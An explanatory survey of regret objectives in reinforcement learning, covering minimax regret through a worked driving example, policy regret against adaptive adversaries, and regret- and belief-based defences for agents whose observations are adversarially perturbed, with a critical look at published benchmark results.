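# Regret Objectives and Harm Avoidance in Safe and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning

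## What is regret, and regret compared with what?

Regret is the gap between what a decision-maker achieved and what some alternative would have achieved in the same circumstances. Statisticians and game theorists worked out the idea in the early 1950s. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to act for reward, have since used it to harden agents against tampered sensor readings, choose which situations an agent should practise on, and prove how fast an agent can learn while it stays inside safety limits. They all report a number called regret, but they often calculate it differently because they compare their agents with different alternatives.

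### Policies and values

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states (such as the positions and speeds of cars on a stretch of road), a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. At each step the agent sees the state, acts, receives a reward and moves to a new state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) starts from a more general model, in which the agent receives only observations and the true state of the world may be hidden. The MDP is the simple case where the observation reveals the state, which it no longer does once someone tampers with the observations.

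A policy, written π, is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes. Its value V(π) is the expected sum of rewards from following it:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ·R(s₁, a₁) + γ²·R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here s and a are the state and action at each step, R is the reward, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy, π\*, has the highest value. The probabilities and rewards are usually unknown at the start, so the agent has to find a good policy by acting.

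Regret is then a subtraction:

regret = V(comparator) − V(agent)

The comparator is the policy or situation against which one measures the agent. Six of them matter for safe and adversarial reinforcement learning.

| Comparator | Regret | What one needs to know | What zero means |
|---|---|---|---|
| The optimal policy | Σₖ [V(π\*) − V(πₖ)] over episodes k | The best value attainable in the true environment | The agent acted optimally in every episode |
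| The best fixed policy in hindsight | max over π′ of Σₜ Vₜ(π′), minus Σₜ Vₜ(πₜ) | How each fixed policy would have scored in each round t | The agent matched the best single policy, though a changing one might have beaten both |
| The best policy for each possible environment θ | max over θ of [max over π′ of V(π′; θ), minus V(π; θ)] | A list of possible environments and the best value in each | The policy is optimal in every environment on the list |
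| The same agent without an attack μ | V(π) − V(π, μ) | The attack, or the limits on it | The attack costs nothing, but the policy may still be poor |
| The best policy that respects a constraint | max of V(π′) over policies with cost C(π′) ≤ d, minus V(π) | Rewards, costs and the budget d | The agent earned as much as the best policy within budget, perhaps by overspending |
| A default policy π₀ | V(π₀) − V(π) | What the default is, and its value | On average the agent did as well as the default |

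The first formula is the usual one in learning theory, and *First-Order Regret in Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) gives it in this form. The third fits an agent whose designers are unsure of something, such as the reward function in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), where each candidate reward function counts as a possible environment. The comparison with the unattacked agent comes from *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2023). Oddly, its comparator uses the agent's own policy, so changing the policy also changes the standard.

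The meaning of negative regret depends on the policy used for comparison. Expected regret against the optimal policy can't be negative, because no policy has a higher expected return. Regret against a default policy can be negative, which is good because it means the agent did better than the default. Negative regret against the best policy within a budget is a warning, since an agent can only get a higher expected return than that policy by exceeding the budget. Even an agent that does better than the default on average can do worse in individual cases, and a separate measure, counterfactual harm, counts only those cases.

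### Three speeds on an uncertain road

A driver must pick a speed before knowing whether the road ahead is clear or icy. The payoffs combine time saved with the risk of an accident.

| Speed | Clear road | Icy road |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 0 |
| Medium | 80 | 40 |
| Slow | 45 | 45 |

Suppose the chance of a clear road is 80%. Expected value weights each payoff by its probability:

- Fast: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80
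- Medium: 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 72
- Slow: 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 45 = 45

Fast wins when the probabilities are used. Maximin ignores them and picks the option with the highest worst case. The worst cases are 0 for fast, 40 for medium and 45 for slow, so maximin picks slow.

Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in each road condition is the best payoff available in that condition minus the option's own payoff. The best payoff is 100 on a clear road and 45 on an icy road.

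| Speed | Regret if clear | Regret if icy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 − 100 = 0 | 45 − 0 = 45 | 45 |
| Medium | 100 − 80 = 20 | 45 − 40 = 5 | 20 |
| Slow | 100 − 45 = 55 | 45 − 45 = 0 | 55 |

Minimax regret selects the medium speed. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that minimax regret and maximin agree only in special cases, though people sometimes confuse them. Maximin considers only the worst outcome, while minimax regret considers the worst shortfall from the best outcome achievable in the same state of the world. Slow scores 5 points more than medium on ice but 35 points less on a clear road, and maximin does not count that 35-point loss.

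Subtracting the comparator changes the ranking only when one then takes the worst case instead of the average. Expected regret is 9 for fast, 17 for medium and 44 for slow, so fast ranks first, as it does by expected value. The two rankings agree because each speed's expected value and expected regret add up to 89, which is what a driver who learned the road's condition beforehand would average. *Regret Equals Covariance* (Aldridge, 2026) uses "regret" for this kind of gap, here the difference of 9 between 89 and fast's expected value of 80, which decision analysts call the expected value of perfect information.

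Minimax regret also doesn't take into account the 80% chance of a clear road. If that figure is right, a driver who chooses medium gives up an average of 8 points per trip. If it is badly wrong, medium may have the highest expected value, as it does whenever the chance of a clear road is between one in eight and two in three. So the rule is most attractive to someone who doesn't trust their probabilities.

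A standing objection to minimax regret is that adding an option nobody picks can change the choice. Suppose a fourth option, driving a snow plough, pays 0 on a clear road and 110 on ice. The best payoff on ice is now 110, the largest regrets become 110 for fast, 70 for medium, 65 for slow and 100 for the plough, and the choice changes from medium to slow. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) argues that this is no sound reason to dismiss the rule, because a unique minimax-regret choice is never dominated (no other option does at least as well in every state and better in some). That seems right, but anyone who trains an agent this way still has to decide which policies the comparator may be chosen from, and that decision can change the result.

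Mixing options can also lower the largest regret. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* considers a planner who can split a population between two treatments without knowing which is better. Maximin gives everyone the same treatment, while minimax regret divides the population so that a single error doesn't affect everyone. Likewise, a driver who goes fast on a random quarter of trips and medium on the rest has an expected regret of 15 on either kind of road, whereas always driving at medium speed has a largest regret of 20.

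### From one decision to many

In 1950 Abraham Wald published a theory of statistical decisions based on guarding against the worst case. Leonard Savage, reviewing the book in 1951, proposed measuring each action against the best action in the same state. According to the historical notes in *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019), Savage called this quantity "loss" and disliked the word "regret", which he thought too emotional; the name seems to come from John Milnor, also in 1951. Savage objected that plain maximin is "ultrapessimistic" because in some problems it makes the same choice whatever the data show. He defended the regret version by arguing that when people with different beliefs must act together, minimising the largest loss keeps the largest sacrifice any of them must make as small as possible.

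James Hannan extended the idea from single decisions to repeated games in 1957. His work led to online learning, the study of algorithms that must predict or act round after round with no assumption about where the data come from. Orabona introduces it with a guessing game. In each round an adversary secretly picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the player's loss is the squared error. No strategy can guarantee small errors against an arbitrary opponent, but a player who guesses the average of all the numbers so far is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best single guess in hindsight. Orabona proves that the total regret of this strategy after T rounds is at most 4 + 4 ln T. For a thousand rounds the bound is about 32, or 0.03 per round.

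Researchers call such an algorithm "no-regret", which is a little misleading because its total regret may grow forever. The total only has to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero (or below).

### When the opponent reacts

Comparing an agent with a fixed alternative in hindsight assumes that the recorded events would have been the same if the agent had acted differently. This is true of weather, but not of an opponent who watches the agent and adjusts.

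Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, pinned the trouble down. Let X₁, X₂, … be the player's actions and let the loss fₜ in round t depend on the whole history of actions. Then for a fixed alternative action y:

standard regret = max over y of E Σₜ [ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y) ]

policy regret = max over y of E Σₜ [ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − fₜ(y, …, y) ]

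In each round's comparison, standard regret replaces the learner's action with y for that round only and keeps its earlier actions unchanged. Policy regret replaces the learner's action with y in every round from the start and lets the adversary respond to that. The two are equal when the adversary ignores past actions.

An example from Arora and colleagues shows how much standard regret and policy regret can differ. The adversary assigns no loss in round one. From round two on, it assigns a loss of 1 per round if the player's first action was a particular action y, and no loss otherwise, regardless of the player's later actions. A player who opens with y loses 99 points over 100 rounds. Standard regret is zero, because every available action has the same loss in each round. Policy regret is 99, because playing any other action throughout would have led to no loss. Arora and colleagues add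 that an algorithm could even lower its standard regret on purpose by finding an action that provokes the adversary into punishing all actions equally. This would make the alternatives look bad without teaching the algorithm which actions are good.

They also prove that no algorithm can keep policy regret growing more slowly than T against every adaptive adversary, because an opponent with unlimited memory can punish the first move forever. If the adversary remembers only the last *m* actions, the player can achieve slower growth by repeating each chosen action for a block of rounds and learning only from the block's average loss. After the first *m* rounds of a block, the adversary remembers only the current action, so the average is close to the loss the player would have had by playing that action from the start. This method learns more slowly, and for a fixed number of actions the regret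 bound rises from the order of T^(1/2) to T^(2/3).

A follow-up, *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018), asserts that standard regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it has a clear one, which is how much the agent would prefer to have acted differently in the situations it actually met. An agent that randomises enough can estimate this from its own experience, whereas policy regret depends on how the world would have responded to a history that never happened. Bowling and Elelimy concede that their measure cannot rank two agents, since each meets different situations. Their defence holds up for judging whether an agent adapts well. For judging safety, this limitation is serious, because the measure doesn't penalise an agent for steering itself into bad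 situations, only for how it acts once there.

### Objective or yardstick

Regret also plays two roles that are easy to mix up.

In learning theory, analysts use regret to measure how much reward an algorithm lost over its whole learning run, including its early mistakes. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes it as the expected loss from following the learner's policy instead of the optimal one. The learner can't compute its own regret because it doesn't know the optimal value. Regret serves the same purpose in tasks without episodes, but the formula is different. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) starts from T times the best long-run reward per step, minus the reward collected in T steps. Minimising cumulative regret is equivalent to maximising expected cumulative reward, as *Deep Exploration via Randomized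 Value Functions* (2017) notes. The advantage of reporting regret is that its average per episode should go to zero for any reasonable algorithm, so a reader can tell whether the algorithm is approaching the optimum without knowing what a good score would be.

When regret is a training objective, the policy is trained to reduce it. Belaire and colleagues look for the policy π that minimises the largest value of V(π) − V(π, μ) over all permitted attacks μ. Training requires this largest value, or a usable approximation, at every update. They use an approximation because there may be infinitely many attacks to check, which makes the exact value infeasible to compute.

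A good result in one role does not imply a good result in the other. A bound on cumulative regret shows that an algorithm soon earns nearly as much as the best policy in the environment where it learns, but it does not cover what happens when somebody alters the algorithm's observations. A policy trained to have low regret under attack may have lost a lot of reward during a long training run. In a single known environment with the optimal policy as comparator, minimising regret and maximising reward select the same policy, because V(π\*) is a constant. The two objectives differ when the comparator's value varies between circumstances and training targets the worst of them, as with the driver's clear and icy roads, or when the comparator depends on the agent's own policy, as in the defence against altered observations.

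## How does a regret objective defend an agent whose observations are altered?

An agent acts on what it observes, so a false observation can make a good policy choose a terrible action. For example, a car trained to stop at stop signs may drive through a junction if someone has altered the sign to look like a speed limit sign. Belaire and colleagues train agents to prefer actions that still yield nearly as much reward when the observation is slightly wrong. In their tests, this often protected agents better than earlier defences. But their version of regret compares a policy only with itself, so an agent can get a perfect score without doing anything useful.

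### What the attacker can do

The usual model of the problem comes from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020). It adds an adversary to the ordinary MDP. At each step, the adversary takes the true state s and shows the agent an observation z instead. The agent chooses its action based on z, but the reward and next state depend on that action and s. For example, a car whose GPS position is a few metres off may plan a turn that would be sensible at the reported position and hit a wall.

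The adversary also has to stay close to the truth. Belaire and colleagues let it move each component of the observation by at most ε:

N(s) = { z : |zᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every component i }

If the observation is an image with brightness values from 0 to 1, then ε = 3/255 allows each pixel to change by up to three brightness steps out of 255, which a person would hardly notice. An agent that knows ε can't tell what the true state is, but it knows that state lies within ε of what it observes.

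For a fixed policy, finding the most damaging adversary is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the adversary earns whatever the agent loses. Finding the best policy against such an adversary is harder. Zhang and colleagues prove that a policy based only on the current observation may have to randomise to do well, and that sometimes no such policy is best in every state. In their three-state example, the adversary shows the agent the wrong state each time, and the policy that is optimal without an attack earns no reward. A policy that picks actions at random still earns some, because it ignores the observations that the adversary alters.

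### Smoothing the policy, or planning for the worst

Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on how much an attack can cost:

largest value of [V(π) − V(π, μ)] ≤ α × largest distance between π(s) and π(z)

The left side is the policy's value without the attack minus its value under the worst attack μ, taken at the state where the gap is largest. On the right, z ranges over the permitted observations of s, and the distance is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two action distributions give to the same set of actions. So if the policy acts almost the same on s and on every z near it, no attack can reduce its value much. This is the argument for regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training loss whenever nearby observations lead to different actions.

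However, the bound is very loose. The constant α is the largest reward multiplied by 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²], which is about 19,800 when the discount γ is 0.99. At that discount, two values can differ by at most 200 times the largest reward, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 1%. The bound is a reason to smooth the policy, but it rarely provides a useful guarantee.

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced RADIAL in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*. This regularisation method focuses on changes that could alter the agent's choice of action. Many agents use a network to estimate each action's Q-value, the total reward expected from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. RADIAL calculates a lower and an upper bound on each Q-value over all the observations an attacker is permitted to produce. If the chosen action's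 lower bound is above every other action's upper bound, no permitted attack can change the choice. Otherwise, the loss penalises the overlap between the bounds.

Suppose the network estimates a Q-value of 10 for the chosen action, with bounds of 8 and 12, and a Q-value of 6 for another action, with bounds of 4 and 9. The ranges overlap by 1. RADIAL adds a safety margin of half the gap between the two estimates, here 2, and multiplies the sum of 3 by the gap of 4, for a penalty of 12. Two actions with nearly equal Q-values incur almost no penalty, since confusing them does little harm.

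Regularisation makes successful attacks rarer, but it doesn't steer the agent away from places where one wrong action would be disastrous. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both routes are safe without an attack, and both policies may be equally smooth, but a small deviation on the route near the bomb is fatal. In the paper's tests on the Atari game BankHeist, with ε = 3/255, a RADIAL agent scored 1176 under projected gradient descent (PGD), which adjusts the observation in small steps to change the agent's current action, but 508 under PA-AD, which trains an adversary to plan over the whole game.

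Maximin methods deal with the bomb directly by asking how bad each action could turn out to be. CARRL, from Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, leaves a trained network as it is and changes only the final choice of action:

chosen action = the a with the highest value of [ min over s in N(z) of Q(s, a) ]

The exact minimum takes too long to compute while the agent is running, so CARRL uses a lower bound on it. Everett and colleagues also bound how much worse the chosen action can be than the best action in the true state. This difference is regret in its more familiar sense, though the bound depends on the network's Q-values being correct.

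CARRL's caution can lower its score. In tests by Belaire and colleagues, it scored 13 in Pong with no attack, where the other agents reached the maximum of 21, and 18.5 in Freeway, where most scored 29 or more.

WocaR, the method of Liang and colleagues, looks further ahead. It trains a second network to estimate the value of each action under the worst attack:

Q̲(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ min over a′ in A(s′) of Q̲(s′, a′) ]

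Here s′ is the next state and A(s′) is the set of actions that an attacker could trick the policy into taking there. The minimum is over only these actions, so it leaves out terrible ones that no permitted observation would trigger. The method therefore plans for attacks on later steps without training an attacker.

Belaire and colleagues count WocaR as a maximin method, but its training loss combines the worst-attack value with ordinary reward and a smoothness penalty that is heavier in states where the choice of action matters most. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it among the regularisation methods. A poor score for WocaR is therefore weak evidence against maximin itself.

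Another way to defend an agent is to train it on attacked observations. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) does this by alternating between training the agent and training its attacker, but the agent may learn to resist only that attacker. Belaire and colleagues report that PA-ATLA, a later version of this method, scored 3449 on a simulated hopping robot but only 1564 under random noise, a far cruder disturbance than the attacks it had trained on. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) instead leaves the policy unchanged and trains one network to flag suspicious observations and another to repair them.

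### Measuring a policy against itself

Belaire and colleagues try to minimise the regret V(π) − V(π, μ), which is essentially the gap that Zhang and colleagues had bounded. Belaire and colleagues measure both values from the state the agent observes, because the agent can't see the true one.

Regret is measured against the same policy without an attack, not against the best available policy, so an agent whose rewards don't depend on its surroundings has zero regret, however little it earns. A parked car has zero regret, as does the random policy in the three-state example. The random policy was the better choice there, but zero regret alone doesn't show whether a policy's insensitivity to its surroundings is useful.

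Minimising the largest regret is also impractical, for three reasons. First, there may be infinitely many adversaries to check, and training against a selection of them may not protect the agent from the rest. Second, one can't work backwards from the last step, as ordinary Q-learning does, because the agent reaches different states with and without the attack, so there is no single next state whose regret one could minimise and then build on. Third, policy-gradient methods would have to simulate the combinations of altered observations along each path, and the number of combinations grows very quickly.

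So Belaire and colleagues replace regret with an approximation they call Cumulative Contradictory Expected Regret, or CCER:

CCER(z) = R(z, a) − min over s in N(z) of R(s, a) + γ · E[ CCER(z′) ], where a = π(z)

CCER is the reward that action a would earn if the observation were true, minus the lowest reward the action could earn in any nearby state, plus the discounted CCER of the next observation z′. This formula applies at every step, whether or not anyone has attacked.

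The agent *can* minimise this sum one step at a time, because the difference in rewards depends only on the current observation and action. The rest of the sum is the CCER from the next step onward. Lowering that later CCER never raises the total, so the best plan from one step contains the best plan from the next. In effect, CCER turns the problem into an ordinary MDP with a penalty for each action, and standard algorithms apply.

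However, the approximation can miss delayed harm because it derives the next observation z′ from z as if z were the true state. Suppose a robot near a ledge moves forward. The move earns an immediate reward of 0 in both the observed state and the true one, but in the true state the robot falls on the next step and loses 100. CCER compares the two immediate rewards, which are equal, and then continues from the safe state. If the rewards near that safe path are all equal, CCER is zero while the true regret is about 100. The measure works best when danger immediately affects the reward.

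### One decision with three speeds

Suppose a car observes a clear road, but a permitted attack could be hiding an obstacle. The table gives the car's reward if the observation is correct and its reward in the worst neighbouring state. With only one step, CCER is the difference between these two rewards.

| Speed | Reward as observed | Reward in the worst neighbouring state | CCER |
|---|---|---|---|
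| Fast | 10 | −20 | 30 |
| Moderate | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only CCER stops the car. Maximin picks the moderate speed because its worst case, 4, is the best of the three. Minimax regret with the best action as comparator also picks the moderate speed, whose largest regret is 4. The largest regret is 24 for going fast and 10 for stopping, which gives up 10 points if the road is clear. Because of its choice of comparator, CCER is *more* conservative in this example than the maximin rule it was meant to improve on.

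Belaire and colleagues know that minimising CCER can make an agent too cautious, and in one of their algorithms they weigh it against ordinary value:

utility = value − β × CCER

β sets how much weight caution gets. In the example, fast scores 10 − 30β, moderate 6 − 2β, and stopping 0. Fast scores highest when β is below 1/7, and stopping does when β is above 3. Moderate, the sensible speed, scores highest across the wide range in between. Everett and colleagues had described a similar trade-off for CARRL, subtracting a multiple of the spread in an action's possible Q-values, and had pointed out that if the multiple is large enough, performance no longer affects the choice.

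### Three ways to train on CCER

A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the Q-value of every action and takes the action with the highest value. RAD-DRN (RAD stands for regret-based adversarial defence) adapts the DQN to estimate each action's CCER instead and take the action with the lowest. It samples ten states near the observation to find the worst neighbouring reward.

A second network then decides when to be cautious. It trains for 500 episodes without attacks to maximise the utility above, but it can choose only between the action with the highest value and the action with the lowest CCER. In the example, those are fast and stop, so the agent never drives at moderate speed. It goes fast when β is below 1/3 and stops when β is above 1/3, even though at β = 1/3 moderate is worth more than 5 points and the other two are worth nothing. In a longer task, the two candidates change from step to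 step, so the effect may be less crude, but the agent can never choose a compromise that is second-best on both measures.

RAD-PPO builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts action probabilities directly and in small steps. RAD-PPO makes an action more likely when its CCER is lower than the policy's average in that state. RAD-PPO agents earn plenty of reward in practice, even though the gradient in the paper contains CCER and no ordinary reward, which would seem to favour the parked car. For the robot tasks, Belaire and colleagues built their method into WocaR's code, whose loss includes ordinary reward, and this probably keeps those agents moving.

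RAD-CHT is the only one of the three that trains against attackers. It uses ideas from cognitive hierarchy theory, a model of how people reason about opponents in games. The agent and the adversary both start out acting at random. In each later round, the agent learns to minimise CCER against a weighted mix of all earlier adversaries, and the adversary learns to minimise the reward of a similar mix of earlier agents.

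### Driving, robots and Atari

Belaire and colleagues published their comparisons in 2023 and 2024. The most striking use a highway simulator where the agent earns points for time in the fast lane and has to avoid collisions. For each agent, they trained a separate attacker, the "worst-case policy", which shifts the apparent positions of nearby vehicles. The attacker could move them about 20% further than the distances RAD-DRN sampled in training. The scores are averages over 50 random seeds.

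| Method | No attack | Worst-case policy | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (no defence) | 24.91 | 3.68 | 15.71 |
| PPO (no defence) | 22.8 | 13.63 | 15.21 |
| CARRL | 24.4 | 4.86 | 12.43 |
| RADIAL | 28.55 | 2.42 | 14.97 |
| WocaR | 21.49 | 6.15 | 6.19 |
| RAD-DRN | 24.85 | 22.65 | 18.8 |
| RAD-PPO | 21.01 | 20.59 | 20.02 |
| RAD-CHT | 21.83 | 21.1 | 21.48 |

RADIAL scores highest without an attack, at 28.55, but falls to 2.42 under attack, the lowest score. RAD-PPO starts lower, at 21.01, and falls only to 20.59. Some of RAD-PPO's lead may come from PPO itself. The RADIAL and WocaR agents in this test used DQN, and PPO with no defence scored 13.63 under the same attack, well above all three earlier defences. RAD-DRN is the fairer comparison because it is also a variant of DQN, and its score of 22.65 is still far higher than theirs.

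The other driving tasks were less one-sided. On a roundabout, CARRL kept its full 9.75 points under the worst-case attack and beat all three RAD methods. At an intersection, RAD-DRN scored a perfect 10 with and without the attack, while RAD-CHT scored 4.52 without it and 4.50 with it. Like the parked car, RAD-CHT had almost no regret because the attack barely lowered its score, but it scored less than half as much as RAD-DRN.

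Another highway test shows why it may be better to limit the harm mistakes cause than to prevent them. The attacker interfered only at chosen moments, and Belaire and colleagues recorded how often it changed the agent's action. It succeeded in 5% of attempts against RADIAL, which scored 4.16, in 40% against RAD-DRN, which scored 9.9, and in 60% against RAD-CHT, which scored 20.1. Ranking the defences by how few attacks succeeded would have reversed their order by score.

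These numbers are a little hard to reconcile. The table lists about six attempts for RADIAL. If that means six per episode, a 5% success rate would leave at least seven in ten episodes with no changed action, and it's hard to see how the average could then fall so far from an unattacked score of about 22. The paper describes the data as an example set, so it is safer to treat them as an illustration than as a measurement.

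The gains were much smaller on simulated robots. The scores below are for the maximal action difference (MAD) attack at ε = 0.15. This attack looks for the observation that changes the agent's action the most.

| Robot | PPO | RADIAL | WocaR | RAD-PPO | RAD-CHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 970 | 2401 | 1510 | 2783 | 2910 |
| HalfCheetah | 1483 | 4008 | 3530 | 4240 | 4180 |
| Walker2d | 680 | 3895 | 3928 | 3922 | 4228 |

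RAD-CHT's scores have a spread of ±699 on Hopper and ±539 on Walker2d, so several of these leads could be noise. Most of the PPO and RADIAL figures match those Oikarinen and colleagues had already published, which suggests that Belaire and colleagues reused them instead of rerunning the agents. Oikarinen and colleagues had trained the RADIAL agents for Hopper and Walker2d against attacks half as large as those tested here.

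RAD-PPO usually did best in the Atari games. Under the worst-case attack in RoadRunner, for example, it scored 33,960 and WocaR scored 25,570. RAD-DRN did badly in Pong, where its score fell from 21 to 14 while WocaR kept 18.7. Belaire and colleagues explain that regret measures differences between outcomes, so the agent has little to learn from when rewards are rare or mostly the same. The formula for CCER is consistent with this explanation. Nearly every step in Pong earns zero whatever the agent does, so CCER is also zero until somebody scores.

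They attribute RAD-PPO's much better result of 20.1 to the superiority of PPO. That can't be the whole explanation, because PPO without a defence fell to −20 under the same attack.

### Were the attacks strong enough?

A defence can look robust only because the test was easy. The worst-case attackers trained for only 10,000 frames, which Belaire and colleagues call very brief but sufficient for a simple problem. During testing, they could interfere only on every second step on the highway and every fifth step in Atari, because more frequent attacks caused too many failures to be informative. These attackers were strong enough to defeat RADIAL, but the tests don't show whether longer training or constant interference would also defeat the RAD agents.

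The robot tests are easier to judge because later papers used a wider range of attacks. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) tests its robots against six attacks, including three designed to reduce the agent's long-term reward rather than just change its next action. Robust Sarsa (RS) learns the long-term value of actions and uses it to steer the agent towards bad ones. SA-RL and PA-AD train an adversary over whole episodes. RAD's robot scores cover only random noise, MAD and PGD. Random noise has no target, and MAD and PGD look for a different action without checking whether it is worse. Oikarinen and colleagues found cases in which a PGD attack raised the agent's score.

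A defence can appear successful under one attack and fail under another. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), a WocaR agent on one task scored 3629 without an attack and 3150 under the MAD attack, but 1171 under the RS attack with the same ε of 0.075. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) also describes early defences built on the model of Zhang and colleagues as not robust enough against stronger attacks.

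None of this shows that RAD would fail in the same way, and its aim of avoiding situations where a mistake would have serious consequences should help against an adversary that plans ahead. But good scores under MAD are weak evidence that it would withstand one. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) includes RAD in a comparison that uses PA-AD, but some of the same researchers wrote it, and it proposes a successor based on beliefs about the true state. Independent tests under RS, SA-RL and PA-AD would be stronger evidence.

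## What do beliefs about the true state, or adapting during deployment, add to the defence?

CCER compares the observed state with the worst state nearby, even if the agent is unlikely to be there. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham) replaces that worst case with an average over the states the agent might be in. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) instead trains several policies and learns during deployment which one works best against the actual attacker. Both methods usually outscored RAD in tests, but the second has to run for some episodes, and sometimes fail, before it works well.

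### From an observation to a belief

An agent under attack can't see the true state and has to infer it from the observation. The usual model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which adds to an MDP the probability of each observation in each true state. The agent keeps a belief b, which gives a probability to every state it might be in, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

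b′(s′) is proportional to P(z′ | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum predicts the next state s′ from the old belief, the last action a and the transition probabilities T. The factor P(z′ | s′) then corrects this prediction using the new observation z′.

Suppose obstacles block 20% of roads and a car observes a clear road. If nobody has interfered, the car's belief that there is an obstacle falls to zero. If an attacker hides every obstacle, the observation carries no information and the belief stays at 20%. If the attacker hides half of them, the belief is 0.1/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 11%.

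The right belief about the true state depends on the attacker's strategy, which the agent doesn't know. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, point out that an ordinary POMDP can't represent this because its observation probabilities are fixed. If the attacker's strategy is fixed and known, the problem becomes an ordinary POMDP. Otherwise, even approximating the best defence is NP-hard, according to *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Practical methods therefore have to guess what the attacker would do.

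### Averaging instead of assuming the worst

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham define the adversarial counterfactual error, or ACoE, as

ACoE = V(z) − U(b)

V(z) is the policy's value if the observation z is true and nobody attacks. U(b) is the same policy's value under attack, starting from the belief b. As in RAD, the policy is compared with itself, so a parked car still has zero error.

ACoE is hard to minimise directly, so they use a surrogate called cumulative ACoE, or C-ACoE:

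C-ACoE(z, b) = R(z, a) − R(b, a) + γ · E[ C-ACoE(z′, b′) ]

R(b, a) is the average reward of action a over the states in the belief. CCER uses the minimum over nearby states instead. The table applies both measures to the car from the previous section, which observes a clear road and now believes there is a 20% chance of danger.

| Speed | Reward as observed | Reward in danger | Average reward under the belief | Error with the belief | Error in the worst case |
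|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −20 | 4 | 6 | 30 |
| Moderate | 6 | 4 | 5.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The belief cuts the error of driving fast from 30 to 6. Stopping still has the smallest error, so the agent needs ordinary reward to keep moving.

The surrogate, C-ACoE, can also miss delayed harm, as CCER does. If the robot in the earlier example believes there is a 20% chance that it is about to walk off the ledge, its ACoE is about 20, because it would lose 100 points by falling. But if the attacker can't disguise the fall, C-ACoE is zero, because the immediate rewards are equal and the next observation is accurate.

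Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham prove a limit on how far C-ACoE can be from ACoE:

| ACoE − C-ACoE | ≤ γKΞ / (1 − γ)

K is the highest value of any state. Ξ bounds how much the attack can change the probabilities of the next observation, compared with what would follow if the current observation were true. The surrogate is therefore accurate when the attacked world and the observed world lead to nearly the same next observations. At a discount of 0.99, the limit on the surrogate's error is 99KΞ, which is about as large as K when Ξ is 1%.

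Ξ is also a crude measure. It uses total variation distance, which reaches its maximum of 1 whenever two distributions don't overlap, even if the positions they describe are a millimetre apart. A second version of the proof therefore uses Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the positions are. The limit this version gives is small when nearby states have similar values and lead to similar places, but beside a ledge they don't. The paper treats the difference in what happens next as outside the agent's control, even though the robot could have stood still.

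### Training with the error

The main algorithm modifies PPO, which makes an action more likely when it has a positive advantage, meaning that it turned out better than the policy's average from that state. The modified advantage is

ordinary advantage − λ × C-ACoE from this step onward

where λ sets the weight on caution. RAD-PPO's gradient, by contrast, contained no ordinary reward. There is also a version for deep Q-networks that picks the action with the highest Q-value minus λ times its error. It can therefore choose the moderate speed, which RAD-DRN couldn't.

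In the one-step example, the belief version makes driving fast worth 10 − 6λ and driving at moderate speed worth 6 − 0.4λ, so the car drives fast until λ reaches about 0.71. With the worst-case errors, it would slow down at 0.14. At the paper's setting of λ = 0.2, the car drives fast in the belief version and at moderate speed in the worst-case version.

That is bolder than the belief justifies. If the chance of danger really is 20%, fast earns 4 on average and moderate earns 5.6. Subtracting only a fifth of the error has the same effect here as lowering the believed chance of danger from 20% to 4%. Still, more caution didn't help in practice. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 on the HalfCheetah robot lowered the score from 5538 to 4286 without an attack, and from 4986 to 4021 under the MAD attack.

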